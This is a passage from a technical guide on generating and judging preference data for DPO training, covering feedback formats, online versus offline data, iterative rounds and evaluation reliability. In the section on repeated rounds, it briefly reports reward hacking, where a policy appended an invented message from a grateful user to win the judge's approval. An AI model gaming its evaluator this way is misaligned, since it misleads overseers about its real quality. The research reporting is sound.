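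Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate over an older OpenAI model by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A team that evaluates its policy in the same format it used for training may therefore get an overly favourable result.

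### Calibration, ties and bunched scores

A judge's scores are calibrated if the same score means the same quality on every prompt. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the reward model trained on ratings gives scores that mostly fall between 0 and 4, and each number has a fixed meaning. The best model trained on comparisons gives rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, but these can be interpreted only relative to the rewards for other responses to the same prompt, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward.

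DPO only needs the responses to each prompt to be ranked correctly, and a judge can rank them poorly even when its scores look accurate overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation with reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three-quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, so the overall correlation partly reflected which prompts tend to get good answers.

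GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and two-thirds of the pairs tied. Choosing the highest-scored of four responses gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have given. Landesberg recalibrated several judges' scores without changing their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% but didn't improve the choice of response, because a rescaling that keeps the order can't correct a wrong ranking or break a tie. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-5.2 as the judge achieved 69% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while Llama 3.3 70B achieved only 19%.

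Asking the judge to compare responses recovered much of the information lost in scoring. On 7,000 pairs, comparison cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved from 21% to 61%. These figures include 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. When two responses had tied scores but different reference scores, GPT-5 picked the one with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time. However, in a stricter test that used four responses per prompt and counted tokens, comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both with GPT-5 and with a smaller judge.

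Comparisons can also produce a winner when there is no real difference between two responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average scores GPT-4o mini gave two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, and those from GPT-4.1 mini differed by 0.36. Both judges still picked winners when asked to compare the responses, and often changed their verdict when asked again.

Style also influences comparisons more than separate scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of responses that four open models had already judged and rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The models switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when they compared the pair, but only 9% of the time when they scored each response separately. When two responses both followed all of their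 formatting instructions, the models gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also resist changes in style, so these results alone don't show that scoring is better. A further test by Tripathi and colleagues addresses this objection by pairing a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. Scoring and comparison both usually identified the better response. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons when that response broke one or two instructions, but hardly affected scoring. The finding applies most clearly to requirements that are easy to check, and may not extend to matters of taste.

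Pairwise comparisons can contradict one another. On UltraFeedback responses, Llama 3 8B preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases, and Llama 3 70B did so in 7.6%. Scoring each response separately avoids this, because numerical scores always put the responses in a consistent order.

A reasonable compromise is to score every response, then compare only the tied ones, in both orders and with a tie still allowed. For the four notices, this takes four scoring calls and two comparison calls instead of 12 comparison calls. Breaking the tie between B and C adds little for DPO, which learns less from close pairs. Breaking a tie matters more when the top-scoring responses tie and the team needs to choose the best one.

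### Checklists and written critiques

A checklist, or rubric, splits the judgement into smaller questions. A rubric for the water notice might look like this:

| Requirement | Points available | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the day and hours | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives the phone number | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Is under 100 words | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests storing some water | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
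| Is polite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

B and C have the same total but different faults. The team can pair A with B to teach the policy to include the phone number, or A with C to teach it to keep to the word limit. The team can also use a program to count the words, so that the judge answers only the questions that need judgement.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* uses rubrics of this kind for questions about images. Strong models write a separate rubric for each question, and every criterion has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. The judge scores each response three times, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the pipeline uses the median. The weighted total then determines which responses form pairs for DPO.

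The rubrics raised a 30-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 71.7% to 74.8%, while asking the judge to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 69.2%. Even with rubrics, accuracy fell slightly on one benchmark. When used for training, pairs chosen with rubrics raised a policy's average score on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7, but pairs chosen only by whether the final answer was right lowered it to 75.8. A right answer can follow from poor reasoning, which a rubric can penalize. Some of the benefit may come from knowledge the stronger models put into the reference answers rather than from the checklist format.

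Written critiques are harder to use as training labels. Wang and colleagues used annotators' explanations to train models to write a justification before naming the better response. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for similar models trained to give only the verdict. The training set had fewer than 7,000 examples, with loosely structured explanations, so a larger or more consistent set might do better.

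Critiques can also be used to train a critic model. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on UltraFeedback's critiques, and GPT-4 rated its criticism 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for Meta's chat model of the same size. GPT-4 also wrote the training critiques, so it may have favoured a model that imitated its style. Beyond this, critiques are probably most useful for guiding revisions, as in SPaR, and for helping people find faulty scores.

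### Which format to use

Few experiments compare more than two formats at once (*AIR*, which tests six, is an exception), so these recommendations combine results from different models and tasks.

| Situation | Feedback to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of responses per prompt | Scores | The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of responses |
| A few close responses and a strong judge | Comparisons in both orders, with ties allowed | Scores may hide small differences |
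| Several definite requirements | A checklist | It shows which requirement each response missed |
| Single responses with a thumbs up or down | Good or bad labels, used with KTO | The data contains no pairs |
| Keeping every response above a fixed standard | Calibrated ratings | Rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed scale |
| Responses to revise or audit | Critiques | The text identifies the fault |

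For an ordinary DPO pipeline, scores with a short written reason are a good default because they are cheap and the team can later change the minimum gap, add an offset or try KTO without calling the judge again. But anyone training a reward model on comparisons should consider collecting them directly. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues got disappointing results when they converted ratings into comparisons for this purpose.

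## Generating the data once or in rounds

A team can generate preference data all at once before training, in a new batch after each training round, or continuously as the policy changes. LLM-jp-4 used one fixed set, while SynPO and Self-Rewarding generated new data each round. Newer responses usually help a policy that already writes well, but a few rounds seem to bring most of the benefit. A weak policy may learn more from other models' responses than from its own.

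### How stored pairs go stale

Stored responses written by another model differ from the policy's own writing from the start. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, found that GPT-2 Large assigned a clearly lower probability to summaries by a PaLM 2 model than to its own. Even responses the policy wrote itself become less typical of it as training goes on.

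Suppose half of a policy's answers open with a needless apology, and the judge marks these down. In a stored set with two answers per prompt, half of the pairs contrast an answer that apologizes with one that doesn't, and only a quarter compare two answers without an apology. Once training has cut apologies to 1% of answers, half of the stored pairs would still train the policy on a difference it has already learned. In 98% of fresh pairs, neither answer would apologize, so the judge would compare them on other faults.

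Reward models also become outdated as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues think this is partly why their policy did better when the judge scored new responses directly than when a reward model trained on the judge's labels scored them.

### What each schedule costs

The table compares schedules for 50,000 prompts. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and each training update uses 128 prompts. The table assumes that generating and judging 100,000 responses in bulk takes three hours. A single update's 256 responses take 40 seconds, because the batch has to wait for the slowest response.

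| Schedule | Responses | Judge calls | Pauses for new data | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One offline set | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 3 hours |
| Three rounds, a third of the prompts in each | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3 | 3 hours |
| Three rounds, all prompts in each | 300,000 | 300,000 | 3 | 9 hours |
| Continuous, three passes through the prompts | 300,000 | 300,000 | About 1,170 | 13 hours |

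Splitting the prompts among three rounds provides fresher data than generating everything at once, without requiring more responses. Continuous generation takes the same number of responses as three full rounds but pauses training far more often. A team can avoid much of the waiting by training on slightly old responses while the next ones are being generated. In its reinforcement learning stage, *Thomson* allows responses from a policy up to five versions old.

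### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues made an early case for continuous generation. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model with DPO on pairs of its own responses. At every update, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt, and PaLM 2 Large compared them in both orders to label the pair. Guo and colleagues also trained the same model with offline DPO on existing human-labelled pairs, and human evaluators compared the two resulting models.

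| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

In a four-way comparison of summaries, evaluators preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%; the rest were ties. Online training was also more stable. The offline policy's win rate over the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while the online policy's kept rising.

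These comparisons don't isolate the effect of fresh data, because the online and offline versions also used different judges and different models to write the responses. Guo and colleagues' test of smaller judges suggests that the judge mattered a great deal. The table shows how often Gemini Pro preferred online DPO's summaries.

| Judge during training | Against the SFT model | Against offline DPO |
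|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 95.2% | 82.1% |

Online DPO did worse than offline DPO on human labels when it used either of the smaller judges. In a helpfulness test with a larger policy, though, online DPO won 59% of comparisons against offline DPO even when it used the smallest judge.

Continuous feedback also takes a lot of data. The policy's behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples, far more than one person could judge. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later kept the online judge in *Direct Advantage Regression* but asked it for scores, which they used to weight SFT examples. They report better results than with Guo and colleagues' binary verdicts.

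### How often to refresh the data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested timing more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generated the responses. In the offline run they never copied them, so the original model generated every response. A program checked the maths answers, and one reward model scored the open-ended ones throughout.

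| Weights copied | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

Refreshing the responses helped a lot, but refreshing them at every update was hardly better than less often. On maths, copying the weights every 100 updates worked as well as copying them after every update. In the 50,000-prompt example, that would mean about four rounds per pass through the prompts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates new responses at every update, scored about the same on maths and Arena-Hard but lower on AlpacaEval 2, at 75.2.

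Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already had extensive instruction training, so its own responses were good enough to learn from, but some policies' responses are not.

### When other models' responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, gave five models two rounds of DPO. In each round, the responses came either from UltraFeedback's pool of models or from the policy itself. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the round 1 source listed before the round 2 source.

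| Model | Start | Pool | Own | Pool, pool | Pool, own | Own, pool | Own, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

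Llama 3 always did better when trained on its own responses, while the three weakest models always did better with responses from the pool. Zephyr did best when trained first on the pool's responses and then on its own. Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing training into two stages. In "preference injection", the policy seldom writes a response that the judge rates highly, so it needs varied examples from elsewhere. In "preference fine-tuning", it already writes some good responses and benefits more from high-quality data.

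To separate the effect of these qualities from the effect of who wrote the data, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the pool's but less varied. In the first round, Llama 3's responses raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the pool's. After a round on the pool's responses, further training raised the score by 3.0 points with more of the pool's responses, 8.6 with Llama 3's, and 12.5 with Zephyr's own, even though Llama 3 was still slightly ahead of Zephyr on the benchmark. Training a model on its own responses therefore seems to have some benefit beyond the quality of the responses.

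To find where the first stage ends, a judge compares two of the policy's responses to each prompt with two from the outside dataset, making four comparisons. The boundary score is the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite share, but the algorithm and results fit this definition.) The team should train on the outside data if the score is below 0.5 and on the policy's own responses if it is above 0.5. At the start, Llama 3 scored 0.62, Zephyr 0.40, Qwen2.5 0.35, Phi-2 0.23 and Pythia 0.22. One round of training on the outside data raised Zephyr's score to 0.66. The test used 2,000 prompts and took about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

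The table contains 15 choices between the two sources, three for each model, and the score correctly predicted the better source in 14. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses. This record is less impressive than it looks, because many of the differences among the weaker models are under two points. The score also depends on the judge and the dataset. It doesn't measure the contrast within each pair, so selecting data by score would probably exclude delta learning data from two models weaker than the policy, even though Geng and colleagues found such data useful.

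On-policy data is therefore a good default for a well-trained chat model, but not a general rule. A team with a weaker model can check the boundary score, start with outside responses if the score favors them, and check again after a round. It can also mix the two sources, as *AIR* does. Switching to on-policy data can also hurt performance with losses other than DPO. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 with the SLiC-HF loss instead, moving from the pool's responses to the model's own cut its score from 28.9 to 12.7.

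### What theory says about fresh data

DPO compares only the responses in its pairs, so it can fail to control how likely the model is to produce other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the stored pairs contain only A and B.

| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 60% | 2% |
| B | 45% | 30% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 97% |

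Both policies make A twice as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. But policy 2 almost always generates C, which nobody has judged. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 2.10, compared with 0.05 for policy 1. Sampling a few fresh responses would reveal the problem.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Offline DPO can guarantee a good policy only if the data covers every response a policy might generate. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies close to the reference model, because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's current responses. Offline training can still generalize well because real networks share weights across responses, but this is not guaranteed.

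HyPO adds a penalty to offline DPO based on how far the policy has moved. It trains on stored pairs and uses fresh responses only to measure that movement, so the fresh responses need no labels. HyPO beat DPO on summarization and on AlpacaEval 2. It suits a team that has the resources to generate new responses but not to label them.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show why a few rounds can be enough. Each update moves the policy closer to the best one, so its next batch contains more useful comparisons. In their simplified model, cutting the remaining error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many pairs offline, but only a fixed number of extra batches online. With a specially designed sampling rule, two rounds are enough. The proofs assume large batches and a judge whose verdicts follow the true preferences.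 Kim and colleagues also warn that repeated training on one AI judge can make a policy degenerate.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Every new batch needs judging, so a team might save money by labelling only the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method in online DPO. The method first picks the prompts for which the policy's output is most uncertain, then picks the pairs of responses to those prompts with the widest gap in DPO's implied reward.

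Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, this gave no consistent improvement over picking pairs at random. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and training also took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues think random pairs from the current policy are already informative. The selection rule may also be partly responsible, because a wide gap means that the policy already strongly favours one response. If the judge prefers the same response, training on that pair teaches the policy little.

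Active selection did help one model, Gemma 2B. Training it for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. The study tried only one selection rule, so others, such as those in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, might work better. Random choice is still the sensible starting point for most teams.

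### A warm start for reinforcement learning

Offline preference data can also prepare a policy for online training. *Thomson*, from the information company Thomson Reuters, ran two stages of DPO on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model before reinforcement learning. The first stage used a broad mixture of preference data. The second taught research skills using the pairs described in the section on tree search, whose continuations branch from decision points in other models' completed tasks.

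Several open models wrote the continuations, and the team formed pairs in three ways:

- For planning and searching, they preferred a stronger model's continuation to a weaker one's, because they had no reliable way to score these steps.
- For summaries and reports, a judge scored how well the sources supported each claim. The best and worst versions formed a pair if their scores differed by at least 0.10.
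- For tool use, a program preferred continuations that searched for evidence.

Working offline allowed the team to use judges too expensive to run throughout reinforcement learning, and to give the stronger model an expert's marking scheme when it wrote the chosen response. They could also relabel stored material when their criteria improved. In the second stage, they used a lower learning rate, a stronger KL penalty and only one pass through the data to protect what the model had learned in the first stage.

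A warm start can do harm if it narrows the policy too much, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce good responses that the policy sometimes writes. The team checked for this with reward@k, the average reward of the best of $k$ responses. If a policy's three responses to a prompt earn 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, its reward@1 is 0.5 and its reward@3 is 0.9. A narrower policy that always earns 0.6 has a higher reward@1 but less room to improve. On tasks held out from DPO, the trained model scored higher than the original at every $k$ tested. This measures only the starting point for reinforcement learning, but in Olmo 3's experiments, most of the gain from DPO remained after reinforcement learning.

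*Agentic-DPO* (2026) combines stored and fresh data. For each step of an expert's completed task, the expert's action is the chosen one, and the next step the policy writes from the same point is the rejected one. The rejected actions are therefore the policy's own mistakes, but the policy never has to complete a whole task. Since the expert supplies every chosen action, the policy could learn to recognize the expert's format instead of what makes the expert's actions better. *Agentic-DPO* counters this by presenting the same task in several formats.

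### What changes over many rounds

Repeated rounds can amplify a judge's small biases, especially if each round uses the latest policy as its new reference model. In the earlier example, the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. With $\beta$ changed to 1, one round of DPO raises the policy's chance of writing the longer answer from 50% to 55%. The chance stays at 55% in later rounds if the team keeps the original reference model. If the team updates the reference each round, the odds multiply by 0.55/0.45 every time, and the chance reaches 65% after three rounds and 88% after ten. In this idealized case, ten rounds with an updated reference have the same effect as one round with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

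Longer answers are the most visible result. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, two rounds of training on its own responses made Llama 3's answers 29% longer, while Zephyr's best schedule more than tripled their length. Self-Rewarding's answers more than doubled in length. Guo and colleagues controlled length by changing the judge's instructions. Asking the judge to favour short or very short answers cut the average from about 120 tokens to about 90 and 40 respectively, but human quality ratings fell from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26.

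A policy can also learn to exploit the judge. In Guo and colleagues' early runs, the policy began adding an invented message from a grateful user after its response. They stopped this by telling the judge to treat such responses as unhelpful. Oh and colleagues found a more serious case, in which a weak judge favored the policies over the SFT model in more than 90% of comparisons while the policies' benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

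Responses to the same prompt also tend to become more alike, which leaves fewer useful pairs for the next round. If the scores of four responses have a standard deviation of one point, about half of prompts yield a pair that meets LLM-jp-4's minimum gap of two points. If the standard deviation shrinks to half a point, only about 2% do.

### What to log and when to stop

| Log each round | Warning sign |
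|---|---|
| Win rate over the previous round, from a judge that didn't label the data | It falls to about 50% while the training judge still reports gains |
| Average length, and how often the chosen response is longer | Length grows faster than quality |
| Similarity of responses to the same prompt | Samples become near-duplicates |
| Share of prompts that yield a pair | It drops sharply under the same filters |
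| Average reward of one response and of the best of 16 | The first rises while the second falls |
| KL divergence from the original SFT model | It jumps without a matching gain in quality |
| Scores on a fixed set of maths, coding and factual tests | Any falls by more than its usual variation |

These checks should use the same prompts every round, and those prompts should be kept out of the training data. With 500 prompts, a win rate below about 54% could be due to chance, so a small gain in one round is weak evidence for continuing. It also helps to read a few dozen responses each round, because the invented grateful user would not have shown up in any of these numbers.

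Two or three rounds are reasonable for a policy that already writes well. A team should stop earlier if the outside judge's ratings stop improving or if an ability the team cares about gets worse. It should save the model after every round because the last one isn't always the best, as SynPO's Arena-Hard scores showed.

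## Testing a pipeline and finding which choice helped

A benchmark score can rise after preference training for reasons unrelated to the choice a team wanted to test. The new dataset may have more pairs than the old one, or the benchmark's judge may give higher scores to the same style as the judge that labelled the data. To find out what helped, a team has to change one thing at a time and know how much its scores vary between identical runs.

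### Why published gains are hard to compare

The RIP paper (Yu et al.) and the timing paper (Lanchantin et al.) both start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Before any preference training, the model scored 20.9 on AlpacaEval 2 in the first paper and 27.3 in the second. That gap is larger than many gains reported for new methods, so we can't tell from the final scores, 57.8 and 83.1, which method is better.

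Two papers can use the same benchmark name for different measurements. AlpacaEval 2 originally used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the opponent, but *Olmo 3* switched the judge to GPT-4.1, which cut the cost by about 90%. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running such tests, describes two versions of Arena-Hard. The first has 500 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and an older GPT-4 as the opponent. The second has 750 prompts, newer opponents, and either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, used two other judges for its development experiments and warns that those scores are comparable only within one table.

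Scores on tests with fixed answers can also mislead, because they depend on which answer formats the grader accepts. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.7% on grade-school maths when the grader accepted only one format, and 62.9% when it accepted others. Training that taught only the format could therefore look like a large gain in maths.

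Unequal tuning also makes some methods look better than they are, because researchers often try many settings for their own method and few for the baseline. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for DPO and each method they compared with it. After this tuning, the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse.

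Li compared the original DPO with 19 variants, running each method five times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. No variant was significantly better than the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, 19 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false winner. SimPO was clearly worse than the original, by 11.5 points, but came first among the five methods tested on a 7-billion-parameter model. A result from one model size may therefore not hold at another, though Li's training data covered only grade-school maths.

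### The same judge in training and testing

If the same judge labels the training pairs and grades the trained policy, its mistakes can be scored as improvements. In the preference leakage experiments by Li and colleagues, this bias was fairly small when the judge only labelled pairs for DPO. When the judge also wrote responses that the policy imitated, the bias grew with the share of those responses in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. In this case, the bias was largest in the smallest models.

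*Olmo 3* has this kind of overlap. GPT-4.1 rated the judged pairs, wrote some of the candidate responses and graded AlpacaEval 2. In one development run, preference training raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 29.8 to 45.4 but lowered the score on IFEval, which a program grades, from 82.1 to 79.3. The overlap probably explains only part of the 15.6-point gain, because labels alone had a small effect in Li and colleagues' experiments. The two benchmarks also measure different abilities, so both changes could be real. The team says it dislikes the style that scores well on such benchmarks, but that a small lab benefits from the attention.

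To estimate a judge's bias toward the policy it was used to train, a team can train one policy with each of two judges and have both judges compare the policies. Suppose policy A wins 58% of comparisons under the judge used to train it and 46% under the judge used to train policy B. If the two judges are equally biased toward their own policies, A's true win rate is the average, 52%, and each judge inflates its own policy's win rate by six points.

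### What length control corrects

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change a score. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers and compared these with its ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

Their correction uses logistic regression to predict the judge's verdicts:

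$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The weight $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict, and $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. The length-controlled win rate sets the middle term to zero. If the two models are otherwise equal, $\phi = 1$, and the model's answer is longer than the baseline's by $s$, its predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68%, before the correction and 50% after it.

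With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction doesn't fully remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the regression also needs both long and short answers from a model to separate length from quality. If a model always writes more than the baseline, its corrected score depends on extrapolation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds that controlling length across a whole benchmark doesn't remove a reward model's length bias when that model picks among several responses to one prompt.

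Newer judges may need less correction for length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between answers. But the correlation could also be low because judges prefer long answers on some prompts and short ones on others, so a team should still report average length beside every win rate.

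### How repeatable the scores are

Running the same test twice gives different results, even with the judge's temperature set to zero. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same answers from two models to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Three runs gave similar overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to another. These changes mostly cancelled out in the overall score, but the small differences that remained were enough to rank the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

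Changing the judge or its instructions can also alter many verdicts without moving the average much:

| Change to the judge | Change in overall score | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None, run again | About 1 point | 21.2% |
| Told to put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 | 0.2 | 38.3% |

The judge was more consistent without reasoning, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing between identical runs. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the judge was more consistent partly because it made fewer distinctions.

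These results matter for labelling as well as testing, because a preference dataset uses the individual verdicts. Close calls were the least stable. When Yorke reran the judge, about 43% of ties changed, compared with about 5% of the most decisive verdicts. This is another reason to require a minimum score margin.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested ten models, judging each ten times, and found less variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.13%. Yorke's two models were nearly equal, which probably produced more close comparisons. Even with Gemini's steadier verdicts, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the rankings were too small to be reliable. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so rerunning the judge would not fix the problem.

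A second judge can also change the conclusion. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, 12 held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only 8 held with every judge. Tests of agents vary even more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise.

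Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave very consistent verdicts but strongly favoured one position. They also warn that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole drop, because the judge and people would have to agree by chance 71% of the time. The 85% figure excludes cases that people called a tie, which may account for much of the difference. Anyone reporting agreement should therefore say how they counted ties.

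### AIR: changing one part at a time

*OpenDataArena* (2025) compared datasets in more than 600 training runs with identical settings, and Djuhera and colleagues did the same for five public preference datasets. Such experiments show which dataset is better but not why. *AIR* (April 2025) varied a dataset's annotations, instructions and response pairs separately.

Each experiment started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. The prompts came from ShareGPT, and the responses came from a pool of 17 open models that included the one being trained. Llama 3.1 70B normally scored the responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained the model with ordinary DPO for one pass over the data, using the same training settings and usually 30,000 pairs. GPT models judged four of the six benchmarks. The other two, LiveBench and the Eurus suite, used known answers or programs to score responses.

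The first comparison was between two kinds of judge. Skywork-Reward, a classifier that outputs only a score, ranked first on RewardBench at the time, with 94.3%. Llama 3.1 70B, which writes its score as text, ranked 40th with 84.0%. Yet the policy trained on Llama's scores did 1.4 points better on average, so checking a judge's benchmark rank is a poor substitute for training a policy on its scores and measuring the result.

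The researchers then tried six ways of asking for scores. They repeated the test with another judge, Qwen2.5 72B, and with prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives the average across five benchmarks, including corrections for three arithmetic errors in the published averages.

| What the judge had to do | Llama judge | Qwen judge | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one response | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
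| Score two responses shown together | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| The same, with general guidelines | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| The same, with an explanation | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| The same, with both | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| The same, with both and a checklist | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

Scoring one response at a time did best on all three tests, beating basic pairwise scoring by 1.98 points on the main one. The order of the middle four formats changes from column to column, so the differences among them are probably noise.

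*AIR* concludes that simple instructions work best, but its experiment supports a narrower claim because it didn't include guidelines, explanations or checklists with single responses. The pairwise formats also required two scores instead of a choice of winner, so the result isn't evidence against ordinary comparisons. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the checklists, and a stronger one might have written better questions.

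A single score at temperature zero also outperformed the average of five sampled scores by 1.9 points and a probability-weighted score by 1.4. This result may not hold for large samples, where whole-number scores produce many ties.

To compare ways of choosing prompts, the researchers had several models answer each prompt and measured how much the scores varied. Scores of 8, 8, 8, 7 and 6 have a variance of 0.64, while 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3 have a variance of 4.64. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 gave the best results. On average, they did 2.2 points better than prompts that two large models had rated excellent. Prompts that included earlier conversation turns helped only on the second turn of MT-Bench.

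The researchers also compared different kinds of pair:

| Pairs that worked best | Compared with | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap of 2 or 3 | Gap of 1 | 1.29 |
| Score gap of 2 or 3 | Gap of 4 or more | 5.42 |
| Chosen response scores at least 8 | Chosen response scores at most 6 | 9.35 |
| One response from the policy, one from another model | Both from other models | 1.38 |
| One response from the policy, one from another model | Both from the policy | 2.56 |

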